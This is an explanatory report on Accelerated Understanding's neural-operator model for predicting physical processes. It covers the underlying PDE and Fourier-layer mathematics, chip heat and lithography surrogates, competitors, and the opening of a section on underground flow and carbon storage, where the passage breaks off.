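# Intended scientific and engineering uses of Accelerated Understanding's physics model

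## The company, its model and how it predicts physics

Accelerated Understanding Inc is a San Francisco company that develops an AI model for predicting physical processes, such as the flow of heat through a solid or the movement of air. Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer, started the company in early 2024 and unveiled the model on 25 August 2026. The model takes in numbers that describe a physical system, such as the temperature at many places and times, rather than language, and predicts how the system behaves in space and time. The founders spoke to Reuters before the launch, and Dastin reported in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* that the model had handled five trillion pieces of data in a single query in tests.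 The model is based on neural operators, a family of neural networks that Anandkumar and her colleagues introduced in 2020. A neural operator learns to turn one function, such as the temperature everywhere in a room now, into another, such as the temperature everywhere in the room an hour later.

### The uses the company has named

At the launch, the founders mentioned chip design, robotics, extreme weather and geological data for energy companies. According to Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, an automatic summary of their later podcast interview, the company is selling first to the semiconductor and energy industries, and it trains the model on areas of physics that include aerospace. Anandkumar briefly discussed chips again in October, in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026).

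| Use | What the company said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A grasp of physics can help optimise materials and temperatures with less trial and error in the lab | Dastin |
| | One of two industries it is approaching first, for both design and production | Summify |
| | It already works with chip makers, whom it does not name | Business Standard |
| Energy | The model can sift geological data for energy companies | Dastin |
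| | The other first industry: geothermal exploration, critical minerals, design of energy systems | Summify |
| Extreme weather | The same model can predict it | Dastin |
| Robotics | The same model can power it | Dastin |
| Aerospace | An area of physics in the model's training | Summify |

The company is more committed to some of these uses than others. It is looking for customers in chips and energy. The founders think the model can also handle extreme weather and robotics, though the launch report gives robotics only a single clause. Aerospace appears only as a training area.

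Press reports also tend to conflate the company's model with Anandkumar's earlier research. Business Standard, for instance, moves from the new model to a redesigned medical catheter and to weather agencies that have adopted "her AI model". Both results are older. Anandkumar's essay *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) traces the catheter to a 2024 research paper and the weather work to FourCastNet, a neural operator she built with a team from Nvidia, Caltech, Berkeley and other universities. These results are evidence of what neural operators can do, but they did not come from the system unveiled in August 2026.

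Accelerated Understanding is pursuing contracts with companies before any consumer product. Anandkumar told Dastin that computing providers had supplied the hardware clusters the company uses to develop and run the model, but she would not name them or discuss funding. Nvidia, where she worked for five years and whose chief executive Jensen Huang encouraged the idea, did not answer when Reuters asked whether it was backing the company. The founders had earlier turned down an offer, with a possible 35% stake, to lead Project Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos that wants to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems.

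### Partial differential equations and numerical solvers

Most of the physics in the table obeys partial differential equations (PDEs). A PDE ties the rate at which a quantity changes over time to the way it varies across space. Heat in a solid block is about the simplest case. If u(x, t) is the temperature at place x and time t, then

∂u/∂t = α ∇²u

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point rises or falls. On the right, ∇²u measures how the temperature at that point compares with its immediate surroundings, and is positive where the point is cooler and negative where it is hotter. The constant α describes how quickly heat spreads in the material. So cool spots warm up and hot spots cool down, and both happen faster in silicon than in glass. The same equation holds for every block of the material. Problems differ in the starting temperature, the shape of the block and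 whatever heats or cools its edges. Moving air and water obey longer equations of the same general type.

For most realistic shapes nobody can write down the solution as a formula, so engineers use a numerical solver: a program that solves the PDE step by step on a grid or mesh, without machine learning. It keeps the temperature only at points a distance Δx apart, and moves time forward in jumps of Δt. Along a thin rod, the simplest rule for the heat equation is

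u_new(i) = u(i) + (α Δt/Δx²) · [u(i−1) − 2u(i) + u(i+1)]

where i numbers the points. Suppose the factor in front is 0.25, and a point at 30 degrees sits between two at 20. The bracket comes to −20, and the point drops to 25 degrees. The solver does this for every point, then starts again for the next moment.

Each step is trivial, but a simulation can need a great many of them. In three dimensions, halving the spacing gives eight times as many points, and this rule becomes unstable unless the time step also shrinks to a quarter, so the work goes up 32-fold. A cube of silicon one millimetre across, with points a thousandth of a millimetre apart, has a billion points. Silicon conducts heat well enough that the rule needs steps of just under two nanoseconds, or more than half a million steps to follow one millisecond. Better solvers take longer steps, but they must solve a large set of linked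 equations at each one.

Anandkumar gives two extreme examples of this difficulty. Schrödinger's equation governs the behaviour of all matter, but solving it exactly for a molecule of about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe with current numerical methods. Global climate models cannot resolve individual clouds, which would require several orders of magnitude more computing power than exists. Scientists therefore use approximations that leave out or average over the fine detail, and choosing a good one for a given problem takes expertise. The founders are betting that a neural network can learn better approximations than people have devised by hand.

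### From solver to neural operator

An ordinary neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and both lists have a fixed length. A neural operator is designed to turn one function into another, and the grid is only a way to represent those functions as numbers. For example, the input might be the temperature throughout the silicon cube at the start, and the output the temperature throughout the cube a millisecond later.

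To train such a network, researchers usually run a numerical solver many times from different starting conditions and store each input with its result. They then adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the solver's. Once trained, the network can handle a new case in one pass instead of half a million time steps. A trained model that stands in for a solver like this is called a surrogate. Much of the computing moves into generating the training data and fitting the model, so a surrogate is worth building when people will run it on many cases.

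Besides solver data, the PDE itself provides a training signal. For example, substituting the network's predicted temperature u into the heat equation gives a residual, ∂u/∂t − α∇²u, which is zero at every place and time for an exact solution. Where the residual is not zero, the prediction violates the equation, and training can adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Summify reports that the company trains its model this way, and contrasts the density of this signal with language model training, where a person may give one rating to a whole answer. The residual can be computed at every grid point, provided that the right equation is known.

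The summary calls this method "physics-informed neural networks", which is probably a loose use of the term. Anandkumar reserves it for fitting a network to a PDE without solver data, an approach she notes is typically no faster than a numerical solver. The summary describes using solver data and the residual together, which is closer to her physics-informed neural operator. She argues that such a model could become more accurate than the simulations it trained on.

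Neural operators also differ in how they treat time. FourCastNet predicts the weather a short step ahead, typically six hours, then uses its output as the next input, so errors can build up. The company's model works on four-dimensional data, with three dimensions of space and one of time, so a single query can cover a process over an extended period.

### The Fourier layer

The mathematics starts from linear PDEs, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up. For these the solution has the form

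u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the cause at place y, such as an initial deposit of heat, and G(x, y) is the share of it that reaches place x. The integral adds the contributions from every place. Mathematicians call G a Green's function. A neural operator replaces G with a learned function and stacks several such integrals, with nonlinear steps between them, so that it can also handle PDEs in which the effects of separate causes do not simply add together. Anandkumar lists graphs, Fourier transforms and attention (the mechanism inside language models) as three ways to learn the integrals.

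The Fourier version is the best known. Zongyi Li, Nikola Kovachki, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli and colleagues presented it in 2021. Each of its layers computes

v_next(x) = σ(W v(x) + F⁻¹(R·F v)(x))

- v(x) is a list of numbers, or features, at the point x. An initial step computes them from physical inputs such as temperature, and v_next(x) is the list after the layer has done its work.
- F is the Fourier transform. It breaks v up into waves, from long ones that span the whole domain to short ripples, and records the strength and position of each.
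- R holds learned numbers. For every wave that the layer keeps, R has a small matrix that strengthens, weakens or shifts the wave and mixes the features. The layer keeps the longer waves and discards the rest.
- F⁻¹ is the inverse transform, which adds the waves together into a function of x again.
- W is a learned matrix that acts on the features at each point separately, and is the same at every point. It carries through local detail that the Fourier branch has thrown away.
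- σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, a stack of these layers would amount to one linear operation.

The Fourier transform splits a function into waves, which simplifies the integral when the material is uniform. The share of heat that travels from y to x then depends only on the distance and direction between them, and an integral of that kind becomes multiplication. Under the heat equation, in a uniform block whose edges wrap around, a temperature wave with wavenumber k (a measure of how tightly the waves are packed) shrinks over a time t by the factor exp(−αk²t), so short waves fade much faster than long ones. A single Fourier layer could therefore reproduce the exact solution for the waves it keeps, with those factors in R, W set to zero and σ removed. Real problems have edges, mixed materials and nonlinear behaviour,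 so the network needs several layers and has to learn R from data.

The launch report and the podcast summary both say the company's model is based on neural operators, but neither specifies which type of layer it uses. The Fourier layer comes from earlier research by Anandkumar and her colleagues, and one can say only that the new model belongs to the same family.

### One trained model, several resolutions

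Resolution is how finely space and time are divided into points, and most neural networks have one built in. For example, an image network's filter that spans three neighbouring points covers about 2.3% of the width of a 128-point grid. Refining the grid to 256 points halves the distance the filter covers, so the network performs a different physical operation with the weights it learned on the coarser grid.

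The Fourier layer can use the same parameters on any grid fine enough to represent the waves it keeps. R has one matrix for each wave, and a wave that spans half the block is the same wave on a coarse grid or a fine one. W and σ act on each point separately, so they don't depend on the number of points.

Anandkumar's group has since generalised this. In a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, researchers at Caltech and Nvidia set out a systematic way of converting existing network architectures, including those from computer vision and language, into neural operators. Converting the three-point filter above would mean defining it by physical distance and weighting each term by the grid spacing, so that the sum approximates an integral on any grid. The researchers tested their framework on simulations of moving fluids and of flow through porous material. Caltech reported that converted networks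 trained on 128 × 128 grids stayed accurate on 64 × 64 and 256 × 256 grids, while conventional networks generally lost accuracy when the resolution changed. Nvidia's *AI-Aided Engineering*, a research programme on AI for design and simulation, treats moving beyond a single mesh as a central challenge.

A model that runs on a finer grid gives values at more points, but the extra detail is not necessarily right. If the coarse training data contained no small eddies, the model could not have learned them from that data. The PDE can supply some of what is missing, because training can compute the residual on a finer grid than the data's. In slides from February 2024, Anandkumar (2024) shows a physics-informed neural operator going from training data at 64 × 64 to predictions at 256 × 256, a 16-fold increase in points, and claims that it learns the effects at all scales "perfectly", which is a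 strong claim to base on one example at modest grid sizes.

The appeal to customers is mostly economic, because an engineer could screen many rough designs at low resolution, then run the few promising ones at high resolution on the same model. Summify reports that the company reserves the five-trillion scale for the most complex problems.

### Forward and inverse problems

The problems described so far are forward problems, in which the material, shape and starting state are given and the task is to work out what happens. Weather forecasting is an example. In an inverse problem, the task is to find the causes or design that would produce an observed or desired result. Geological exploration is an inverse problem because geologists must infer hidden rock from the measurements it produced. Much of chip design is too, since the engineer knows the chip's temperature limit and wants a layout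 that keeps the chip below it.

With a numerical solver, the usual approach is to guess a design, simulate it, compare the result with the target and guess again. A surrogate makes each round cheaper. It can also show which way to go. Write a for the design, G(a) for the surrogate's prediction and u* for the target. The mismatch is

J(a) = ‖G(a) − u*‖²

Neural networks are differentiable, so software can compute how J responds to a small change in each number in a. It can then adjust all the numbers at once in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeat. For a design with ten thousand adjustable numbers, testing each one separately would take ten thousand simulations per round. Calculating the derivatives gives the same information with roughly the computation of a few simulations. Anandkumar was presumably referring to this when she told Business Standard that the model gives "directional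 feedback" on how to improve an idea.

Two difficulties remain however good the surrogate is. Different causes may fit the same observations, so a geologist can get an answer that matches the data but is wrong about the rock. A search for the lowest J can also easily select a design that looks good because of the surrogate's error, so someone still has to check the chosen design with a solver or an experiment.

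### What five trillion pieces of data would involve

The likely unit in the five-trillion figure is the data point: one value of one physical quantity at one place and time. Picture a gas in a box, with five quantities at every point (pressure, temperature and the three components of velocity). Put 1,000 points along each of the three dimensions of space and record 1,000 moments:

5 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 5 × 10¹² values

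At two bytes each, that is about 10 terabytes. This grid is only an illustration, because the company has not published the layout of its test. A single instant on a grid with 10,000 points along each side would give the same total but would test something quite different. It is also unclear whether the figure counts only the input or also the output.

Dastin puts the total at about five million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship language models can typically take in. The ratio is numerically correct, but it compares different kinds of data. Temperatures at neighbouring points in a gas are nearly equal, so a trillion of them contain far less independent information than a trillion fragments of text. The launch report also doesn't give the accuracy of the output, how long the run took or what hardware it used.

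Still, this number is why the company dropped the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT. Transformers use attention, which in its full form compares every item of the input with every other. For N = 5 × 10¹² items, that is N², or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs. The work in a fast Fourier transform grows only as N log N, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ here. At a billion billion operations a second and one operation per pair, a single layer of full attention would take more than nine months. The Fourier transform's arithmetic would take a fifth of a millisecond, although in practice moving the data would take far longer.

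Anandkumar had made this argument before the launch in an interview about her research, Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*. She said that industrial problems start at a few hundred grid points per dimension, which leads to hundreds of billions of values or even a trillion, and that for a transformer at that scale "all of the world's compute will not be enough". Her range is about right, since 500 points along each of four axes, with five quantities at each point, make about 300 billion values.

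Her conclusion holds only for full attention on raw data. A transformer could treat the five quantities at a point as one item, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 25. It could also group neighbouring points into patches, as many video models do. Patches ten points wide along all four axes would leave 10⁸ items and 10¹⁶ pairs, which is well within the capacity of present machines. But each patch would compress 10,000 grid points into one item, which might lose fine detail. According to Summify, the company's model processes its data without such compression. That could matter a good deal to an engineer looking for a hot spot a few points wide.

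The same summary, a secondary account of the interview, also reports up to a trillion parameters and training inputs of a trillion values, compared with five trillion when the finished model answers a query. The two input sizes are at least plausible together, since training has to store intermediate results from every layer to correct the parameters, and so needs more memory for an input of the same size. An accelerator chip with 200 gigabytes of memory would hold a fiftieth of the 10-terabyte example, before any computation. With 32 features at each grid point, the output of one layer alone would fill 64 terabytes. The company therefore had to build its own system for splitting a single sample across many machines. If the model does use Fourier layers, the sample is awkward to split, because the strength of every wave depends on every point in the grid and the machines must exchange data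 at each layer.

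## Chip design and manufacturing

Accelerated Understanding has gone further with chips than with any other use. Anandkumar told Business Standard in October 2026 that the company was working with unnamed chip makers, mainly on new designs and the hard physics that comes with them. She gave the example of layout, where engineers packing more transistors into less space have to arrange them "to make sure the physics does not come in the way".

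For semiconductor work, other companies use AI that writes code and reasons through text. Before the launch, the founders told Dastin they thought a more direct grasp of physics was the key to choosing materials and controlling temperature with less laboratory work. In a later podcast interview, according to Summify, they also mentioned the production process and the joint design of a chip's digital and analog parts.

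Digital circuits only have to distinguish a high voltage from a low one. Analog circuits, such as radio receivers and temperature sensors, work with exact voltages, which drift with heat and pick up electrical noise from digital circuits nearby. Engineers usually design the two separately and leave a safety margin. A model that predicted the heat and interference from a proposed layout would let them shrink that margin. The summary probably refers to this when it mentions designs that traditional design flows hold back.

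The company has published no results on chips. The evidence that neural operators can do this kind of work comes from other research, including papers Anandkumar co-wrote at Nvidia.

### Heat and hot spots

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A die (the bare piece of silicon) 20 mm on each side and 0.5 mm thick that draws 400 watts produces about 100 watts of heat per square centimetre, more than ten times what a kitchen hotplate produces over the same area. All of that heat has to travel through the silicon to a cooler.

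Once the power has been steady for a while, the temperatures settle and obey

−∇·(k∇T) = q

Here T is the temperature, k is the thermal conductivity and q is the power released per unit volume. The term −k∇T is the heat flow, which runs from hot to cold and is greater where the temperature falls more steeply and where the material conducts better. The operator ∇· gives the net heat flow out of each small region, which must equal the heat that the circuits inside it produce. This is the heat equation from the previous section with the time derivative set to zero and a heat source added. The conductivity stays inside the derivative because it varies between materials.

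If the power is spread evenly, a heat flow of 10⁶ watts per square metre through a 0.5 mm silicon die, with a thermal conductivity of about 130 W/(m·K), produces a temperature drop of 10⁶ × 0.0005 / 130, or about 4 degrees. But a busy arithmetic unit might give off ten times the average heat per unit area, and the drop beneath it would be nearly 40 degrees if the heat could only go straight through. Some of the heat escapes sideways, so the real drop is lower and depends on the size of the unit and the temperature of its neighbours. These hot spots matter more than the average temperature because a chip has to slow down when any part of it gets too hot. Moving two busy units apart can cool them without reducing the chip's power, but it lengthens the wires between them.

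Manufacturers stack dies to shorten connections, such as those between a processor and its memory, but stacked chips are harder to cool. Each die adds power while the area facing the cooler stays the same, and heat from the dies farthest from the cooler has to cross the others and the joints between them. *Therm-FM* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test stack one millimetre square, with two layers of processor cores on a base die. Copper pillars run through the silicon in thin oxide sleeves, and a 0.04 mm thick layer of solder bumps joins the two core layers.

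The bumps fill about an eighth of their layer. If the solder and the filler around it have typical conductivities of 50 and 0.5 W/(m·K), the layer's average conductivity is about 7 W/(m·K). At the same 100 watts per square centimetre, the temperature would drop by about 6 degrees across the layer, more than across the whole 0.5 mm die. More than 90% of the heat goes through the bumps, so an accurate simulation has to represent structures a few hundredths of a millimetre wide or find a good average for them.

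### The cost of trying many layouts

A numerical solver divides the die into cells and sets up one equation for each. If the cells are cubes with sides of length Δx, the equation for cell i is

Σ k_ij Δx (T_i − T_j) = P_i

The sum runs over the six neighbours j of cell i, k_ij is the conductivity between cells i and j, and P_i is the power released in cell i. Each cell's temperature depends on those of its neighbours, so the solver must compute all the temperatures together.

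At a spacing of 10 µm, the example die has 2,000 × 2,000 × 50 = 2 × 10⁸ cells. At 1 µm, it has 20,000 × 20,000 × 500 = 2 × 10¹¹. Huang and colleagues' detailed model of the small stack had 28.5 million elements, and COMSOL, a commercial solver, took 1,766 seconds to find the steady temperatures. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cells, the die would take about 3.4 hours at 10 µm and about 143 days at 1 µm.

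| Spacing | Cells | One layout | 1,000 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 2 × 10⁸ | 3.4 hours | 143 days |
| 1 µm | 2 × 10¹¹ | 143 days | about 390 years |

This is only a rough guide, since solvers differ and a chip maker can spread the work over many machines. But a thousand layouts is not many when there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign just 20 blocks to 20 positions, and an automatic search can easily propose thousands.

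Engineers simplify their models to save time. Huang and colleagues replaced the bumps and pillars with uniform layers of equivalent conductivity, which cut the model to 8,405 elements and the running time to 6 seconds. This was a 294-fold speed-up without a neural network, with an error of 0.63%. The paper gives its other errors in both degrees and percentages, and these imply that the percentages refer to absolute temperature, so 0.63% is about two degrees. A surrogate has to compete with simplified models like this one as well as with the full solver.

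Very large queries could also plausibly be used for the finer grid. A 1 µm grid gives 200 billion temperatures for the die, so covering 25 moments of a changing workload would require five trillion. The company has not said whether its test involved a chip.

### Neural operators that predict chip temperature

*DeepOHeat* (2023) was an early neural operator for this problem. One part of the network takes in the design, including a map of where the chip releases power and the conditions at its cooled surfaces, and produces a set of coefficients. Another part takes in a position and produces one basis function value for each coefficient. The predicted temperature there is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its coefficient. On industrial designs outside its training data, the network was 1,000 to 300,000 times faster than Celsius 3D, a commercial solver from Cadence. The range is probably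 so wide because the solver's running time varies greatly between designs while the network's hardly changes.

The abstract describes the predictions as "accurate" but gives no figure. Huang and colleagues report accuracy figures from comparing DeepOHeat and several other networks with COMSOL on 100 power maps for their stack. Each network predicted a grid of 101 × 101 temperatures.

| Model | Average error (degrees) | Largest error (degrees) |
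|---|---|---|
| DeepOHeat | 0.152 | 1.494 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.124 | 1.358 |
| SAU-FNO | 0.079 | 0.813 |
| Therm-FM, largest version | 0.008 | 0.162 |

SAU-FNO adds attention and a network for fine detail to the Fourier neural operator. *Self-Attention to Operator Learning-based 3D-IC Thermal Simulation* (2025) introduced it and reported that it was 842 times faster than finite-element solvers. Therm-FM takes a model that other researchers had trained on fluid dynamics and adapts it to heat with 900 simulations, a quarter of them detailed and the rest from the simplified model. DeepOHeat's successor, *DeepOHeat-v1* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), cut the original's error by factors of 1.25 and 6.29 in two test cases and made training 62 times faster.

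An error of a tenth of a degree is more than accurate enough for ranking layouts, but the tests are small. A grid of 101 × 101 points over one square millimetre covers a single plane at 10 µm spacing. At that spacing, the example die has about 20,000 times as many cells.

Each test also kept the stack's materials and structure the same and changed only the power map. A network trained this way can help an engineer place the busy units, but it can't choose between two materials, which is one of the first things the company hopes to do. Moving to another chip requires new training data. According to *Accelerating IC Thermal Simulation Data Generation via Block Krylov and Operator Action* (2025), DeepOHeat usually needs thousands of solved temperature fields. Therm-FM needed only 10 to 30 from the new chip to match or beat fully trained rivals on several measures. If the company's model has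 learned enough physics to need none, that would be a real advance, and a chip maker could easily test it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues have already used a neural network surrogate inside a layout search, in *Fast Thermal driven 3D Fixed outline Floorplanning By Learning based Thermal Analysis*. The surrogate estimated the temperature of each arrangement that the search proposed for a stacked chip. It was about 3,700 times faster than HotSpot, which approximates the chip as a network of thermal resistances. This is similar to the layout work that Anandkumar describes, but on a smaller scale.

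### Lithography

Lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, is the part of chip manufacturing where neural operators have been applied longest. Light passes through a mask carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses project the image onto the resist, a light-sensitive coating, and a developer dissolves part of the coating to leave the pattern. The features are often smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the image blurs, which rounds corners and makes lines print too thin or run into their neighbours.

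Jin, Xu and You (2026), in *LithoSAGE*, set out the optics. For light that arrives from direction s, the field at the wafer is

E_s = F⁻¹[m̂(f) · Π(f − f_c s)]

where m̂ is the Fourier transform of the mask, f is spatial frequency (how many waves fit into a given length) and F⁻¹ is the inverse transform. The function Π represents the lens. It is 1 for the waves that the lens can collect and 0 for finer ones, with a cutoff at f_c = NA/λ, the lens's numerical aperture divided by the wavelength. A common type of machine uses 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, which puts the cutoff at one wave per 143 nm. The brightness at each point is |E_s|², added up over all the directions in the light source.

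The resist coating blurs the pattern further. Light releases acid in the coating. The acid spreads a short way and, during baking, changes how easily the coating dissolves. Jin and colleagues approximate the spreading with a Gaussian blur and the chemistry with simple nonlinear functions, then apply a threshold to determine where the pattern prints.

A Fourier layer goes through much the same sequence: Fourier transform, multiplication, inverse transform and a nonlinear step. The network's structure therefore suits the physics even before training. Chip makers also have a strong reason to want a faster simulator. They deliberately distort the mask so that the blurred print comes out right, a procedure known as optical proximity correction. The usual method for solving this inverse problem reruns the simulator after every adjustment.

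While she was at Nvidia, Anandkumar co-wrote *Generic Lithography Modeling with Dual-band Optics-Inspired Neural Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a lithography surrogate. The network takes in a piece of mask 2 µm square, at one pixel per nanometre. One branch shrinks the image eightfold in each direction, applies a single Fourier transform and keeps only the 50 × 50 lowest frequencies, which capture the influence of distant features. A second branch uses ordinary convolutions to recover the edges, and the final layers combine the outputs of both branches.

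The main test used more than 11,000 pieces of a layer of vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. The reference shapes came from Calibre, a commercial tool from Siemens. The overlap between predicted and reference shapes, averaged over the printed area and the background, was 98.45%, compared with 96.49% on a dense 14 nm design. The speed-up is given as 85 times in the abstract, for a loss of about 1% in accuracy, and as about 80 times in the main text. Both figures are relative to the average speed of the study's conventional engines, Calibre and the academic program Lithosim. The network ran on an Nvidia A100 processor, but the paper does not give the hardware for the conventional engines, so some of the speed-up may come from a difference in hardware.

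An overlap of 98% may be less good than it sounds, because a chip has billions of vias and a single bad one can ruin it. A square via 70 nm wide that prints 1 nm too large on every side still overlaps the correct shape by about 95%.

The study also found that the network, which had trained on finished masks, was less accurate on masks from the early rounds of correction, which still looked like the original design. Its overlap also fell to 92.03% on pieces 8 µm square, larger than those in its training data. Neural operators can change resolution, but when the region changes size, the learned multipliers act on the wrong wavelengths. The tenth wave is 200 nm long on a 2 µm piece and 800 nm long on an 8 µm piece. Yang and colleagues restored the overlap to 98.23% by cutting the large piece into overlapping small ones for the Fourier branch. Jin and colleagues address the problem more directly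 by making the multipliers a smooth function of physical frequency, so that one trained network can work on regions of different sizes.

In a second paper from the same year, *Large Scale Mask Optimization Via Convolutional Fourier Neural Operator*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) addressed the inverse problem by training a network to produce the corrected mask in one pass. They started with training masks from a conventional optimiser. After each round of training, they ran the network's mask and the existing one through a lithography simulator and kept the better one. After five rounds, the network's masks had replaced 26.5% of the training examples for metal wiring and 73.8% of those for vias.

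They tested it against two academic optimisers on ten metal designs and ten via designs, each 6 µm square. The error counts below are the average number of places per design where the printed edge was too far from its target.

| Method | Edge errors, metal | Edge errors, vias | Area processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set optimiser | 139.6 | 165.2 | 0.01 µm² |
| A2-ILT | 128.8 | 288.5 | 0.22 µm² |
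| Neural operator | 45.6 | 2.7 | 138.9 µm² |

The neural operator is 13,890 times as fast as the level-set optimiser and 631 times as fast as A2-ILT. At these rates, one layer of the 20 × 20 mm die would take 33 days on one processor with the neural operator and about 58 years with A2-ILT. With a thousand processors, the neural operator would need less than an hour. Its masks were somewhat less tolerant of changes in printing conditions than the level-set optimiser's, as the band within which edges might move was 10% larger for metal and 13% larger for vias. The study did not include the commercial optimisers that chip makers use. Anandkumar cites this paper in her 2026 essay for a speed-up of "six times", which is probably a slip, since the paper's figure is about 600.

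Besides lithography, chip production includes deposition, etching and ion implantation, which Nvidia lists among the steps that engineers simulate. Nvidia says the memory maker SK hynix used Nvidia software to develop its own AI models for such work. Nvidia's Apollo models also cover lithography. Accelerated Understanding has not said which steps it is working on.

### Vinci and language-model agents

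Vinci, a Palo Alto company, is the closest competitor. Dina (2026) reported in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation* that it raised the money in October 2026 to pay for computing power, staff and new simulation products. Vinci first simulated only heat, then in February 2026 added a simulation of how chip packages bend as they warm up. It plans to cover vibration and electromagnetics later. It had two pilot deployments with customers at the time and wanted 20.

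Vinci says its model runs up to 1,000 times faster than conventional tools with no loss of accuracy. The report does not name the tool or the test, so the figure is hard to compare with the results above. *Physics AI accelerates chip design with Vinci* (Gayton, 2026) describes the product as combining a foundation model with physics kernels so that engineers can compare alternatives early in a design. *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D’s physics-driven AI* (Albertson, 2026) describes hardware engineers testing design changes in a day.

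Vinci began with one kind of physics for one industry and is adding more, while Accelerated Understanding trained one model on several kinds from the start. Accelerated Understanding's broader model would have an advantage where several effects interact, as heat, noise and mechanical stress do in a stacked chip. But a customer with a heat problem will compare how well the two products handle heat, and Vinci has had longer to work on that. Both companies also compete with Cadence and Synopsys, which have added AI-based simulation to the design software that chip makers already own.

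Language-model agents can instead write the code that describes a circuit, run existing design programs, read their reports and revise the circuit. Conventional solvers still calculate the physics, so the agent's results are as reliable as those of the tools it runs, but each trial takes as long as before. At 3.4 hours per layout, an agent using one solver could try about seven layouts a day.

So agents and surrogates may be complementary, with the agent proposing changes and the surrogate predicting within seconds how each one affects the temperature. At least one agent company, ChipAgents, seems to agree, as its Solaiman Rahim contributed the article *Why AI-Driven Chip Design Requires Physics-Aware Co-Optimization* (2026) to Electronic Design. Another start-up, Cognichip, calls its system a physics-informed foundation model for chip design. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Intel's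 chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had invested in Cognichip and would join its board. The company mainly promises to automate labour-intensive design tasks, cutting the time they take from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

### What final sign-off would require

Sign-off is the last round of checks before a chip maker orders the masks. A mistake found later can mean new masks and months of delay, so engineers rely on solvers that have long been tested against real chips. During the layout search, a surrogate can be wrong by a degree and still be useful, because a solver checks the best layouts. Checking five of them at 10 µm spacing would take 17 hours by the estimate above. Using the surrogate for sign-off would mean skipping the solver's check.

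A chip maker would therefore need to know the largest error, especially at hot spots, which can't be inferred from the average. In one test of changing temperatures on an eight-core chip, the smallest version of Therm-FM had a lower average error than SAU-FNO (0.06 degrees against 0.21) but a higher maximum error (3.1 degrees against 2.9).

The test chips would also have to differ in structure from the training chips, because new products usually differ from earlier ones. Shared tests such as *OpenTherm* (2026), a benchmark for temperature prediction in stacked chips, make it easier to compare models, though a chip maker would still want results on its own designs. It would also want measurements from finished chips and printed wafers, because a surrogate that matches its solver perfectly also reproduces the solver's errors.

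Another question is whether the model can detect its own errors. Anandkumar acknowledges in her essay that standard data-driven AI is typically overconfident outside its training data. Heat predictions can be checked using the residual (the amount by which a prediction violates the heat equation), but this check finds sharp errors much better than broad ones. In a uniform material, a one-degree error that rises and falls over 0.1 mm leaves a residual 40,000 times larger than a one-degree error spread over 20 mm. A prediction could be several degrees too hot across half the die and still nearly satisfy the equation at every point.

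One solution is to give the surrogate's prediction to a conventional solver as its starting guess and let the solver correct it until the remaining error is within a set limit. A poor prediction makes the solver take longer but does not change the result. Other hybrids give less protection against poor predictions. *A Composable AI-Accelerated Iterative Solver for 3D-IC Thermal Modeling* (2026) builds AI into the solver, but its accuracy still differs between chips of different structure, a problem it leaves for future work.

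## Energy: underground resources and fusion

Energy and chips are the first industries Accelerated Understanding is approaching, but the company has less to show in energy and has not mentioned any energy customers. According to Dastin and Summify, the uses it has named are analyzing geological data, for example to find geothermal energy and critical minerals (metals and other materials that industry needs and may struggle to obtain), and designing physical energy systems, which could mean anything from a battery to a power station. Business Standard also lists "cleaner sources of energy" among examples of Anandkumar's work, but it does not separate the company's projects from her research at Caltech.

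The company has published no results on energy. Most of the relevant evidence concerns flow through underground rock, a subject on which Anandkumar has worked with Stanford researchers for several years.

### Flow through known rock

Water and gas move underground through pores and cracks. For a single fluid, the flow obeys Darcy's law:

u = −(k/μ)(∇P − ρg)

Here u is the volume of fluid that crosses a unit area each second, P is the pressure, μ is the fluid's viscosity and ρg is its weight per unit volume. The permeability k measures how easily fluid flows through the rock. Under a second equation, the amount of fluid in any small region changes only when fluid flows across its edges or through a well.

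This is harder than heat flow in a chip because permeability varies so much. In one set of simulated reservoirs, described below, it ranges from 0.1 millidarcy to 14 darcys, a factor of 140,000. A thin permeable layer can therefore carry most of the flow, and a simulation that misses the layer gets the flow wrong everywhere.

A geothermal reservoir also needs an equation for heat:

C ∂T/∂t = ∇·(λ∇T) − C_w u·∇T

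C and C_w are the heat capacities per unit volume of the wet rock and of the water, and λ is the thermal conductivity. The first term on the right is conduction and the second is the heat that moving water carries. Heat takes roughly 300 years to spread 100 metres by conduction alone, at a typical diffusivity of 10⁻⁶ m²/s, so a power plant depends on water that circulates through hot rock. If one fracture forms a short path from the injection well to the production well, the water comes back before it has warmed up.

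The equations are even harder to solve when two fluids share the same rock. Each fluid flows more easily when it fills more of the pore space, so the coefficients in the equations change with the solution. A numerical solver therefore has to correct its solution repeatedly at every time step.

### Carbon dioxide storage

The most detailed study of a neural operator for modelling underground flow concerns carbon dioxide storage, which the company has not named as a use. Storage projects inject the gas into deep saltwater formations. Their engineers need to know how far the plume of gas will spread, to decide how much land to lease, and how high the pressure will rise, because high pressure could damage the formation. Modelling the plume requires a resolution of one or two metres in places, but the pressure can spread for hundreds of kilometres.

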